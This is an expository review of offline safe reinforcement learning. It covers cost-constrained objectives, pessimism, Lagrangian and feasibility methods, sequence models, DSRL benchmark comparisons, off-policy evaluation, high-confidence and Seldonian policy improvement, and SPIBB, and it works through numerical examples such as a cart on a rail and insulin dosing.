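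$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le \kappa, \qquad D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon$$

The first limit is the cost budget. In the second, $D$ measures how much the new policy's choices differ from those of the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed. If $\epsilon = 0$, the learner can only copy the behaviour policy, including its harmful choices, but if $\epsilon$ is large, it may choose actions for which the logs provide no evidence. Many algorithms don't set $\epsilon$ explicitly and instead penalise unusual actions.

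### Distribution shift and pessimism

Suppose the people who operated the cart always slowed it down well before the end of the rail. In their logs, hard pushes improve tracking in the middle of the rail. A policy that pushes hard more often will reach the end at speeds that never occur in the logs, so its estimated cost there is a guess. This problem is called distribution shift, and the errors accumulate because each unfamiliar action leads to less familiar states.

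Even when an action appears in the logs, too few trials can give a misleading estimate of its harm rate. Suppose the operators tried an action four times without harm. The estimated harm rate is 0, but an action that does harm 53% of the time would still produce four harmless trials about 5% of the time. The 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate is therefore 53%. After $n$ independent harmless trials the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, so it takes 14 such trials to certify a rate below 20%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%.

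Optimisation makes the problem worse because it selects actions with low estimates of harm. If ten actions each do harm 20% of the time, and the logs contain four trials of each, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one action did no harm in its four trials. A learner that relies on the logged averages will pick such an action.

A pessimistic learner judges each action by the upper end of its plausible harm rate and the lower end of its plausible reward. An action with three harms in 100 trials has an estimated harm rate of 3% and a 95% upper bound of about 8%. The learner prefers it to an action with no harms in four trials, because the upper bound for so few trials is much higher. Most practical algorithms approximate this with penalties inside a neural network, so their estimates don't come with a 95% guarantee.

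### Putting a price on cost

The classic way to handle the budget is a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as a price on cost. The learner maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \kappa\big)$$

and adjusts the price as it goes, raising $\lambda$ when the estimated cost is above $\kappa$ and lowering it when the cost is below. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add such a price to standard offline algorithms.

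The Lagrange multiplier on the cost can oscillate. Suppose the cart has a fast controller with reward 10 and cost 4, and a slow one with reward 6 and cost 0, and the budget is 2. The fast controller scores better when the multiplier is below 1, and the slow one scores better when it is above 1. While the learner chooses the fast controller, the cost is over budget, so the multiplier rises until the learner switches to the slow one, and then it falls. No value of the multiplier makes the learner settle on a cost of 2. Offline, the learner must adjust the multiplier using an estimated cost. If the estimate is below the budget while the true cost is above it, the multiplier falls when it should rise.

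Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that methods of this type tend to oscillate, diverge or end up with policies that earn almost nothing. Their alternative, O3SRL, treats the choice of price as a repeated game against the policy:

1. Replace the reward of every logged step with $r - \lambda\,(c - (1-\gamma)\kappa)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $(1-\gamma)\kappa$ is the budget's share for one step.
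2. Run an ordinary offline algorithm on the relabelled logs for a few updates (ten in the experiments).
3. Draw the next price from a short list, such as five values between 0 and 5, favouring prices that have given the policy a low combined score. A policy that overspends scores lowest at high prices, so high prices become more likely.

The rule for choosing the Lagrange multiplier is a no-regret algorithm, so its average loss approaches that of the best fixed multiplier. It needs only a rough score for the multiplier just tried, which avoids a separate evaluation of the policy's cost in every round. Chemingui and colleagues prove that the average of all the policies is close to the best solution. The error is the sum of the offline algorithm's error, a term proportional to $\sqrt{K/T}$ for $K$ candidate multipliers and $T$ rounds, and a term proportional to $1/K$ because the list of candidates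 is coarse.

In the cart example, averaging the policies means tossing a coin to choose between the two controllers before each episode, which gives a reward of 8 and a cost of exactly 2. But storing every policy takes too much memory, so the version that Chemingui and colleagues tested returns only the last one, and the theorem doesn't cover that version. In the example, training could stop when the last policy is the fast controller, whose cost is twice the budget. The proof also assumes that some policy stays strictly below the budget, which is impossible when the budget is zero.

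### Correcting visit frequencies and penalising unfamiliar actions

COptiDICE, a method from 2022, estimates how often the new policy would visit each situation. For every state $s$ and action $a$ it learns a weight

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}$$

where $d^\pi$ is the share of time the new policy would spend there and $d^D$ is the share in the logs. Suppose hard pushes make up 10% of the logged steps and have an average cost of 0.5, while other steps cost nothing. A policy that pushes hard 30% of the time gives those steps a weight of 3, and its estimated cost per step rises from 0.05 to 0.15. The algorithm searches for the weights with the highest reward whose weighted cost stays within the budget. The weights must also satisfy a flow equation, under which the policy enters each state as often as it leaves. No weight can correct for an action that never occurs in the logs.

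Some later variants train with a semi-gradient, which ignores part of the gradient to make learning more stable. Their weights can then violate the flow equation. They may still identify good actions, but the weighted cost is no longer the cost of any policy that could run, so comparing it with $\kappa$ is not a reliable check on the constraint. Constrained Offline Policy Optimization, also from 2022, addresses a different weakness, the reliance on a single cost estimate, by using a confidence bound on the cost instead.

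Constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ) trains one network to predict future cost and another to predict future reward. It assigns a high cost to actions unlike those in the logs, and it updates the reward predictions only from steps predicted to be safe. If the cost network classifies nearly every step as unsafe, the reward network has almost nothing to learn from. This probably explains why, on simulated driving, CPQ's cost is close to zero but its reward is below that of the worst logged episode.

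### Asking a sequence model for a low cost

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) treats an episode as a sequence, much as a language model treats a sentence. It learns to predict the next action from the recent history, the target reward still to be earned and the target cost still to be incurred. The operator sets both targets at the start of an episode, and the program subtracts each reward and cost as it occurs. The operator can change the cost budget by setting a different cost target, without retraining the model.

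Training teaches the model to match the cost target, even though the budget is only an upper limit. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that few logged episodes have a cost close to the budget, so the model has few examples of how to act when the target is $\kappa$. Their method, B2R, discards every episode whose cost exceeds the budget and shifts the cost targets of the rest so that they all start at $\kappa$. With a budget of 10, an episode whose remaining cost runs from 4 down to 0 becomes one that runs from 10 down to 6. The model then learns from all the safe episodes under the same starting target. When Su and colleagues removed the shift, costs rose in nearly all the tasks they checked and often exceeded the budget.

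Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove how far the results of an ideal CDT can fall from its targets. The gap is at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a step has an unexpected result, and $\alpha$ is the share of logged episodes that have exactly the requested reward and cost. With $H = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, and ignoring the constant, the bound is 12 if a tenth of the episodes match the request and 102 if a hundredth do. If each step costs at most 1, the bound of 102 is useless, because a 100-step episode cannot cost more than 100. Few episodes match an ambitious request, with a high reward and a low cost.

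The bound includes $\varepsilon$ because an episode can have a low cost by luck. In the earlier cart example, chance alone decides which of Policy B's episodes end in a collision. A model that imitates only the collision-free episodes still learns Policy B's behaviour, including its collisions. Filtering the logs by cost, as B2R does, has the same limitation.

RCDT, by Bai and colleagues, keeps CDT's two targets but adds a penalty on predicted cost and a bonus for predicted reward to the training. It also gives more weight to episodes that combine high reward with low cost.

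### Feasibility and hard limits

Feasibility methods handle limits that apply at every moment, such as never touching the end stop, by checking whether a violation is still avoidable. If a cart is rolling towards the end of the rail too fast for any push to stop it in time, its state is infeasible even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

Let $h(s)$ be positive in states that violate the limit and negative elsewhere. The quantity to learn is the worst value of $h$ that the best possible policy would meet from a state onwards:

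$$V_h^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\,\max_{t}\, h(s_t)$$

A state is feasible if this value is zero or less. The algorithm learns the value by working backwards through the logs, marking the states that lead inevitably to a violation. FISOR, a widely used method from 2024, then trains the policy to maximise reward in feasible states and minimise the violation in infeasible ones. Because the policy never has to trade reward against violations, training avoids the oscillation that a Lagrange multiplier can cause.

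Like many offline methods, FISOR learns its policy by imitating logged actions, giving exponentially more weight to those its networks rate higher. At a temperature of 0.5, an overestimate of 1 multiplies an action's weight by $e^2$, or about 7, so a few errors can dominate training. Keswani and colleagues replace the weights with small steps in the direction the networks predict is better, and a second term keeps the action close to the logged one. They prove that the variance of their updates grows only linearly with the variance of the networks' errors.

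*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) extends feasibility to cost budgets. Its method, BCRL, first ignores reward and learns the lowest expected future cost after each action, $Q_C^*(s,a)$, and from each state, $V_C^*(s)$. It then adds the remaining budget $\delta$ to the state and treats an action as permissible if $Q_C^*(s,a) \le \delta$. An ordinary offline algorithm learns to maximise reward, using only combinations of logged steps and budgets that pass this test. Every logged action is permissible at some budget, so the method can use all the data.

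Subtracting each cost from the budget works only if nothing is random. Otherwise bad luck could leave the policy in a state where no action is affordable. BCRL therefore updates the budget by

$$\delta' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

Suppose $\gamma = 1$, the budget is 5, and an action with no immediate cost leads with equal probability to a state with a minimum future cost of 1 or one with a minimum future cost of 5. Then $Q_C^* = 3$, which leaves 2 units of slack. The new budget is 3 in the first state and 7 in the second. The average is 5, so the expected cost stays within the limit, but the policy may incur more cost in the episodes that are going badly. This makes the rule unsuitable when each episode must stay within a limit.

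The proof also requires the exact minimum costs and a policy that takes only permissible actions. In practice, BCRL estimates the costs from the logs and does not block impermissible actions when the policy runs. Brahmanage and Kumar found that training on permissible combinations was enough.

They also tested BCRL on ship traffic in the Singapore Strait, where nobody could experiment with real vessels. The policy steered one ship in a simulator while the surrounding ships replayed their recorded paths, and passing within 555 metres of another vessel counted as a cost. Human captains came that close in 30% of the scenarios and BCRL in 26%, with a spread of three percentage points between training runs. BCRL reached the destination 88% of the time. A competing method reduced close encounters to 11% but never reached the destination. BCRL's gain over the captains is small, and the other ships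 could not react to its manoeuvres, so the test mainly shows that BCRL can learn plausible navigation from logs alone.

### Scores on a common benchmark

Most of these papers use DSRL, a public collection of logged data for 38 simulated tasks. In the 21 SafetyGym tasks, simple robots reach goals, push objects or press buttons among hazards, or run under a speed limit. In the eight BulletGym tasks, a ball, a car, a drone or a four-legged robot moves along a corridor or around a circle. The nine MetaDrive tasks involve driving in traffic.

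DSRL scales the reward so that 0 is the worst return in the logs and 1 is the best. The best logged episode may have exceeded the cost budget, so a safe policy can't always reach 1. DSRL also divides the cost by the budget, so a value above 1 is a violation. The usual budgets are 20, 40 and 80 for SafetyGym and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two groups, and papers report the average over the three budgets.

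Each cell in the table gives reward and then cost, except in the last column, which counts the tasks in which a method's average cost was over budget. B2R's scores come from Su and colleagues, BCRL's from Brahmanage and Kumar, O3SRL's from Chemingui and colleagues, and all the others from Bai and colleagues, who left out the four button tasks. BC-Safe imitates the logged episodes that stayed within the budget. TraC sorts episodes into good and bad, then imitates the good and avoids the bad.

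| Method | SafetyGym | BulletGym | MetaDrive | Tasks over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 6 of 34 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.58 / 3.59 | 0.73 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 | 26 of 34 |
| COptiDICE | 0.45 / 2.91 | 0.54 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 | 26 of 34 |
| CPQ | 0.21 / 1.70 | 0.33 / 1.15 | −0.06 / 0.06 | 14 of 34 |
| CDT | 0.55 / 1.09 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.40 / 0.95 | 11 of 34 |
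| FISOR | 0.42 / 3.81 | 0.39 / 0.03 | 0.36 / 0.08 | 6 of 34 |
| TraC | 0.46 / 0.93 | 0.61 / 0.56 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 4 of 34 |
| RCDT | 0.59 / 0.95 | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.71 | 5 of 34 |
| B2R (21 SafetyGym tasks) | 0.42 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.72 / 0.62 | 3 of 38 |
| BCRL (21 SafetyGym tasks) | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 | 0 of 38 |
| O3SRL (budget of 5) | not reported | 0.51 / 0.16 | not reported | 0 of 8 |

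The older methods that penalise cost or correct visit frequencies exceed their cost budgets in about three quarters of the tasks, often by a factor of three or more. Imitating only the safe episodes (BC-Safe) is much safer than either, and new methods should have to beat it. The methods from 2025 and 2026 mostly stay within budget and achieve clearly higher reward than BC-Safe on the driving tasks.

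Small differences between the newer methods mean little. Leaving out the button tasks, which are hard, raises B2R's SafetyGym reward from 0.42 to about 0.50, closer to RCDT's 0.59, and B2R's cost is then 0.71. RCDT gets the rest of its reward advantage by using nearly the whole cost budget. Results for the same method also differ between papers. For CDT on BulletGym, Bai and colleagues report a cost of 0.77, which is within budget, but Su and colleagues and Brahmanage and Kumar both report 1.04, which is slightly over. On MetaDrive, TraC's average cost is 0.54 in one paper and 0.05 in another. Some methods train a separate policy for each budget, while BCRL, CDT and RCDT use one policy for all three budgets, which is harder.

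Averaging over budgets can also hide violations. A policy whose cost is always 15 has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 under budgets of 10, 20 and 40. The average is 0.875, which is below 1, so the policy counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest budget by half.

Chemingui and colleagues ran a harder test, with a tight budget of 5 on the eight BulletGym tasks. BC-Safe, BEAR-Lag and COptiDICE each exceeded the budget in seven tasks and CDT in six. CCAC, which feeds the budget to its networks as an input, exceeded it in four and CPQ in three. FISOR and CAPS, which switches between several policies trained in advance, each exceeded it in two. O3SRL's average cost over three training runs was within budget in all eight tasks, but it had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two. On one drone task, its cost averaged 0.68 times the budget with a standard deviation of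 1.18, so at least one of the three runs must have exceeded the budget.

### What the logs have to cover

Chemingui and colleagues note that an offline algorithm's error depends on how well the logs cover the best policy, and that with good coverage it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ logged steps. The theory therefore doesn't require logs of every possible behaviour. A common measure of coverage is the largest value of $d^\pi/d^D$, the ratio that COptiDICE estimates as a weight. If the best policy spends 20% of its time in situations that make up 1% of the logs, the ratio there is 20, and the logs are roughly as useful as logs a twentieth the size that match the best policy.

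Under a cost limit, the best policy is the one that earns the most reward while staying within the limit. A million logged steps of reckless driving may contain little information about careful driving. O3SRL can use the same logs for every cost penalty it tries, because the penalty changes the reward but not the system's dynamics, and most measures of coverage hardly depend on the reward. BCRL also needs the logs to cover the cost-minimising policy well, because it uses that policy's cost to determine which actions are permissible.

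Sequence models require more of the data. An algorithm that learns values step by step can combine the safe first half of one episode with the safe second half of another, whereas the theorem for CDT requires whole episodes that have both the requested reward and the requested cost. This may explain the three tasks in which B2R went over budget. Su and colleagues say that the high-reward episodes in those datasets also contain costly actions, and that few examples show the precise control needed near the boundary.

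An engineer can't compute in advance how well the logs cover the best policy, because that policy is unknown. They can at least count how often each kind of situation occurs in the logs, and treat any action with fewer clean trials than required as uncertified.

### Logs with few or no violations

Careful operators produce logs with hardly any accidents, which leaves most of these methods with few examples from which to learn what is dangerous. The logs may still contain dangerous situations. If an operator always cuts the power just before the cart hits the end stop, the last recorded states count as safe, even though the cart would have collided in the next state if the operator had not intervened.

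Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, addressed this problem in May 2026 by bringing in knowledge from outside the logs. Their method, PROCO, works in four steps:

1. A language model receives a description of the task and its safety rule in ordinary words, and writes a cost function. Its instructions are to be stricter than the rule, so that states close to a violation also count as unsafe.
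2. The program checks this function against a few known violations, all of which it must catch, and measures how much of the safe data it flags. If the result is unsatisfactory, the language model tries again.
3. Several neural networks learn from the logs how the system moves. Starting from logged states, they simulate short continuations with some random variation in the actions, and the program keeps those that end in a violation.
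4. A feasibility method learns from the logs and the simulated violations together.

Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from 17 SafetyGym datasets and trained several methods with and without PROCO.

| Method | Safe tasks without PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO | Average reward without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0.50 and 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 0.38 and 0.11 |
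| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.38 and 0.19 |

LSPC restricts the policy to a learned set of safe actions. The failures without PROCO should worry anyone who plans to train on data that contain no violations. FISOR seldom breaks its limits when trained on driving data that include violations, but it broke them in all of these tasks.

PROCO's improvement is large, but "safe" here means an average cost of at most 10 per episode, not the stated goal of zero. Xue and colleagues also kept 100 unsafe samples per task to check the cost function, so the experiment doesn't show how PROCO performs without any. PROCO was less safe when they skipped these checks, and its safety also depended on which language model wrote the cost function.

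The loss of reward is partly due to caution under uncertainty. The networks in the third step were trained only on safe behaviour, so they are least reliable close to danger. The strict cost function helps because the simulation needs only a few steps to reach a state that counts as unsafe. In the navigation tasks, where motion is harder to predict, longer simulations made the policies less safe. With the full set of violations restored, PROCO still made FISOR safer but reduced its reward. It is therefore best suited to data with few violations, though it can't protect against hazards that nobody has described.

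### Changing the budget after training

A hospital may want to tighten its limit on side effects after an incident without retraining its policy. CDT, RCDT, CAPS, CCAC and BCRL all accept a new limit, or budget, at deployment. The newer methods adapt fairly well to the standard budgets. But CDT, CAPS and CCAC all violated the tight budget of 5 in some tasks, and tightening the budget is the change a safety officer is most likely to make.

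Part of the difficulty is that if few logged episodes combine a very low cost with useful work, no input to the network can make up for the missing data. BCRL offers a partial check, because its estimate of the lowest achievable cost shows which budgets are out of reach. But that estimate comes from the same logs and can be too low. A method that could reject budgets it has no evidence for would be more useful than one that accepts any budget, but nobody has yet shown how to do this reliably with neural networks.

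### Tuning without live trials

Every method here has settings that affect safety. O3SRL needs a range of penalty weights, and RCDT needs a reference cost for each dataset. BCRL needs two numbers that control how optimistic its estimates are, and Brahmanage and Kumar found that these affect performance more than its remaining setting. On DSRL, a researcher can run the trained policy in the simulator to check whether the settings worked, but a hospital would have to try each candidate policy on patients, which offline learning was meant to avoid.

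The alternative is to estimate each candidate's cost from the logs with off-policy evaluation. Chemingui and colleagues designed O3SRL to avoid such estimates during training because they are unstable, but a user choosing among finished policies still needs them. Choosing the candidate with the lowest estimated cost also repeats the mistake of choosing the action with the cleanest record. Good settings don't guarantee that a policy stays within budget either. O3SRL's runs on the drone task differed only in their random starting point, yet one went over budget, so a user who trains a single policy can't tell from the settings whether that policy is over budget.

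## Testing an offline policy before it acts

A policy whose estimated cost stays within budget throughout training can still exceed the budget in use, partly because the algorithm chose it for its low estimate. Suppose 50 candidate policies all have a true cost of 11, the budget is 10, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the 50 estimates will average about 8.75, which is within budget. A new estimate of the same policy's cost from fresh data would average about 11. Distribution shift can also raise the true cost, and the system may have changed since the operators recorded the logs.

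A fair test therefore needs data that played no part in training. Niekum, in *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, describes a loop of proposing a policy, evaluating it safely, and accepting or rejecting it. In full, the checks are:

1. Before training, set aside part of the logs. Split them by whole episodes, because steps from one episode resemble each other.
2. Train on the rest and pick one candidate.
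3. Use the held-out episodes to estimate the candidate's reward and cost. This is off-policy evaluation, since another policy produced the data.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound on the reward and an upper one on the cost.
5. Accept the candidate only if the cost bound is within κ and the reward bound is at least what the old policy earns. Otherwise keep the old policy.

### Three ways to estimate the cost

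Importance sampling reweights the logged episodes. An episode counts for more if the new policy would have been more likely than the behaviour policy to take the same actions:

$$\hat J_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,C_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_\beta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

Here $C_i$ is the total cost of logged episode $i$. In the earlier example, hard pushes cost 0.5 each and rise from 10% to 30% of steps. Treating each step as its own episode gives the same weight of 3 and the same correct estimate of 0.15. The method requires the probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose its actions, but not a model of the system.

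If the behaviour policy never took some action that the new policy takes, the estimate leaves out whatever follows that action. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, point out that the estimate is then too low. Underestimating reward is cautious, but underestimating cost makes the new policy look safer than it is. An engineer can reverse the error by scaling the cost $C$ to between 0 and 1 and estimating $1 - C$.

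Fitted Q-evaluation trains a network to predict the future cost of each action under the new policy. It repeatedly applies the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow c + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

to the logged steps, then averages the predictions over starting states. There are no weights to multiply, so long episodes cause less trouble. But where the logs are thin the network extrapolates, and its errors spread to the predictions for earlier steps.

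A doubly robust estimate starts from a model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. For a single step it is

$$\hat v(s) + w\,\big(c - \hat q(s,a)\big)$$

where $\hat q$ is the predicted cost of the logged action and $\hat v$ is the predicted average cost under the new policy. Suppose the model predicts 0.4 for a hard push instead of 0.5. The model alone gives 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The correction adds 0.1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which restores the true 0.15. The standard error is a fifth of that of importance sampling, because the weights multiply an error of 0.1 instead of a cost of 0.5. The estimate is right on average if either the weights or the model is right.

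### Why long episodes defeat importance sampling

Suppose the behaviour policy pushes left or right with equal probability, and the new policy pushes left 66% of the time. The average squared weight for one step is then about 1.1. Over 100 steps it is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, so 13,800 logged episodes give roughly as much information as one episode of the new policy. Over 20 steps it is only 6.7. Doubly robust estimates use the same products of weights, so they help only as far as the model is accurate.

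A lower bound on a policy's expected return can be uninformative even when episodes last only 20 steps. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) tested their bounds on 100,000 episodes of the mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. Returns were scaled to between 0 and 1. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion. Because Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, depends on the possible range, it gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 on the expected return, which can't be negative.

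Their remedy is to cap each weighted return at a constant $c$. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also valid for the true one:

$$\bar Y - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\bar Y$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of the capped values. The method uses a twentieth of the data to choose $c$ and the rest to compute the bound. On the mountain car task, the best cap was around 100 and the bound was 0.154, close to the estimate.

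### High-confidence policy improvement

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues build a complete algorithm around this test. It searches for a candidate with a fifth of the episodes and tests that candidate once on the other four fifths. If the lower bound falls short of the required performance $\rho_-$, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(\text{the algorithm returns a policy with } J_r(\pi) < \rho_-\big) \le \delta$$

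The probability is over the random data, so a test at δ = 0.05 does not guarantee that 95% of accepted policies are good. Suppose 1,000 teams each test one candidate at this level, and 900 of the candidates are bad. Up to 45 bad ones may pass. If all 45 do, and only 20 of the 100 good ones have enough data to pass, the guarantee still holds even though more than two thirds of the accepted policies are bad.

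The capped bound relies on few assumptions but is conservative. Thomas and colleagues also offer a t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed, and a bootstrap, which recomputes the average on 2,000 random resamples of the episodes. They call both "semi-safe" because the assumptions behind them are reasonable but false. On the mountain car, the first improvement took 900 episodes with the capped bound, or 400 when the search also limited how far the candidate could move from the old policy. With the bootstrap, it took as few as 50. Bad policies passed in under 0.6% of cases on the mountain car and never in a grid world or an advertising task. The permitted rate was 5%.

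All these bounds assume the future resembles the past. If the system drifts, the guarantee is only approximate, however many episodes the test uses.

### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, generalise the test from performance to any harm that the user can measure. They call the resulting algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies one or more functions $g_i$ that are positive when behaviour is unacceptable, and the algorithm $a$, given data $D$, must satisfy

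$$\Pr\big(g_i(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

For a cost budget $\kappa$, $g(\pi) = J_c(\pi) - \kappa$. With one constraint on cost and another on reward, the chance of breaking at least one is at most $\delta_1 + \delta_2$. As before, the algorithm picks a candidate with one part of the data, tests it on another, and returns "No Solution Found" if the candidate fails.

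One test of the Seldonian algorithm used a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The policy sets the insulin dose before meals. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar and, at worst, coma or death. An ordinary algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with one to five months of data. The ordinary algorithm was nearly the same program without the safety constraint, so the comparison is good evidence that the safety test works. It is weaker evidence about real patients, whose metabolism may change. The constraint covers the average prevalence of low blood sugar, so a policy that passes can still cause a dangerous episode.

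### Copying the old policy where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduces SPIBB, a method that lets a new policy depart from the old one only on actions with enough data. It counts how often each action occurs in each state of the logs. If the count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the old one. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

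Suppose the old cart policy pushes gently 60% of the time, does nothing 30% and pushes hard 10%, and the logs contain few hard pushes. If gentle pushes look better than doing nothing, SPIBB pushes gently 90% of the time and keeps hard pushes at 10%. A variant can also take poorly tested actions less often than the old policy did, so it would drop hard pushes if they looked bad. The variant has no safety proof, but it was even safer than SPIBB in the experiments.

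For the original version, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's true expected return is at least the old policy's minus

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \big(\hat J_r(\pi) - \hat J_r(\pi_\beta)\big)$$

$|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and the last bracket is the improvement predicted by a model fitted to the logs. The theorem guarantees a real improvement only if the predicted improvement exceeds the first term. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a positive ζ allows the new policy to be worse.

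*More for Less* (2023) rearranges the formula to give the number of samples needed. For a grid world with 25 states and four actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and a permitted loss of a tenth of $V_{\max}$, the formula requires about 33 million samples of every action the policy may change. Laroche and colleagues therefore treat $N_\wedge$ as a setting to tune, and the evidence that SPIBB works in practice comes from their experiments. They generated 100,000 data sets for each setting and measured the mean result and the worst 1% of runs. On randomly generated problems, SPIBB beat the existing algorithms, including high-confidence policy improvement, on both measures.

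SPIBB also handles long episodes better than methods based on importance sampling. For a fixed $V_{\max}$, its error term grows linearly with the planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, whereas Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that importance sampling methods need exponentially more data as the horizon grows. But when SPIBB copies the old policy, it also repeats that policy's harms, and the theorem covers only a single reward.

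Later work tries to reduce the data requirement or widen the method's scope. *More for Less* derives tighter bounds. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known links between parts of the system to apply data from one situation to another. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) extends SPIBB to problems where the policy sees only part of the state and has to remember earlier observations. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), which Thomas co-authored, adds Seldonian safety constraints.

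### What a direct test costs

The alternative to all this estimation is to run the policy and count violations. The earlier rule for harmless trials of a single action also applies to whole episodes. To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.1%, the number of clean episodes must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

For the cart, with episodes of 30 seconds, that is 25 hours of running. For one patient with one episode a day, it is more than eight years.

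A policy that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true violation rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 episodes without a violation. Even at 0.01%, it fails about a quarter of the time. Allowing one violation increases the test to about 4,740 episodes, and the engineer must decide to allow it before the test starts. Because the test exposes people or machines to the policy, it should be run in a simulator or on equipment with a reliable backup policy.

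### Many candidates and hidden causes

Testing many candidates on the same data brings back the selection problem. If 20 unsafe policies each have a 5% chance of passing, and the chances are independent, at least one passes 64% of the time. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of candidates. In the direct test, each candidate then needs 5,989 clean episodes instead of 2,995.

The same problem arises when a team repeats the procedure as new data arrive. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally limited the chance of ever accepting a bad policy to $2\delta$, where $\delta$ is the error rate allowed in each round. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to $k\delta$ for $k$ rounds. Ten rounds at 5% therefore allow up to a 50% chance of accepting a bad policy, while testing at 0.5% in each round keeps the overall limit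 at 5%.

*SNPL* (2025) lets the user choose among many candidate policies and test them with the same data. It adds random noise to each candidate's safety bound and to the threshold before comparing them, so the shortlist depends only weakly on chance patterns in the data. It then widens the bounds to account for the remaining dependence. If no candidate passes, it returns the old policy.

Hidden confounding is harder to correct. Suppose half the patients are robust and half are frail, and a strong dose harms 2% of the robust and 20% of the frail. Doctors can tell the two groups apart but don't record which patient is which. They give the strong dose to 90% of robust patients and 10% of frail ones. In the logs, the strong dose harms 3.8% of those who receive it, but a policy that gave it to everyone would harm 11%.

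All three estimators would give 3.8%, because the two groups look identical in the data. Holding out data wouldn't help, and more logs would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. Recording what the doctors act on would solve the problem. So would randomising some decisions between doses that doctors consider acceptable for that patient, because the probability of each dose would then be known. Without either, an analyst can at least calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to push the policy over budget.

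### Tuning and estimating regret offline

*Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) offers two methods for tuning the previous section's algorithms without live trials. One of them, SOReL, learns an ensemble of models of the system from the logs and trains a policy to do well across them. It predicts the policy's return as the median over simulated runs, and a wide spread between runs is a warning not to deploy the policy.

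To tune the models, SOReL uses the posterior information loss $\mathcal{I}$, which measures how much information is lost by using the learned models in place of the true system. Fellows and colleagues prove that the regret of the best policy for the ensemble is at most

$$2\,\mathcal{R}_{\max}\,\sup_\pi \sqrt{1 - \exp\!\big(-\mathcal{I}^{\pi}/(1-\gamma)\big)}$$

where $\mathcal{R}_{\max}$ is the largest possible regret. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.0001 limits regret to a fifth of the maximum, but a loss of 0.01 gives a bound above the maximum, which is useless. The bound also takes the worst case over all policies, including those that leave the logged situations, whereas SOReL has to estimate the models' error on the logs. The estimated loss is thus a good tuning signal but not a certificate.

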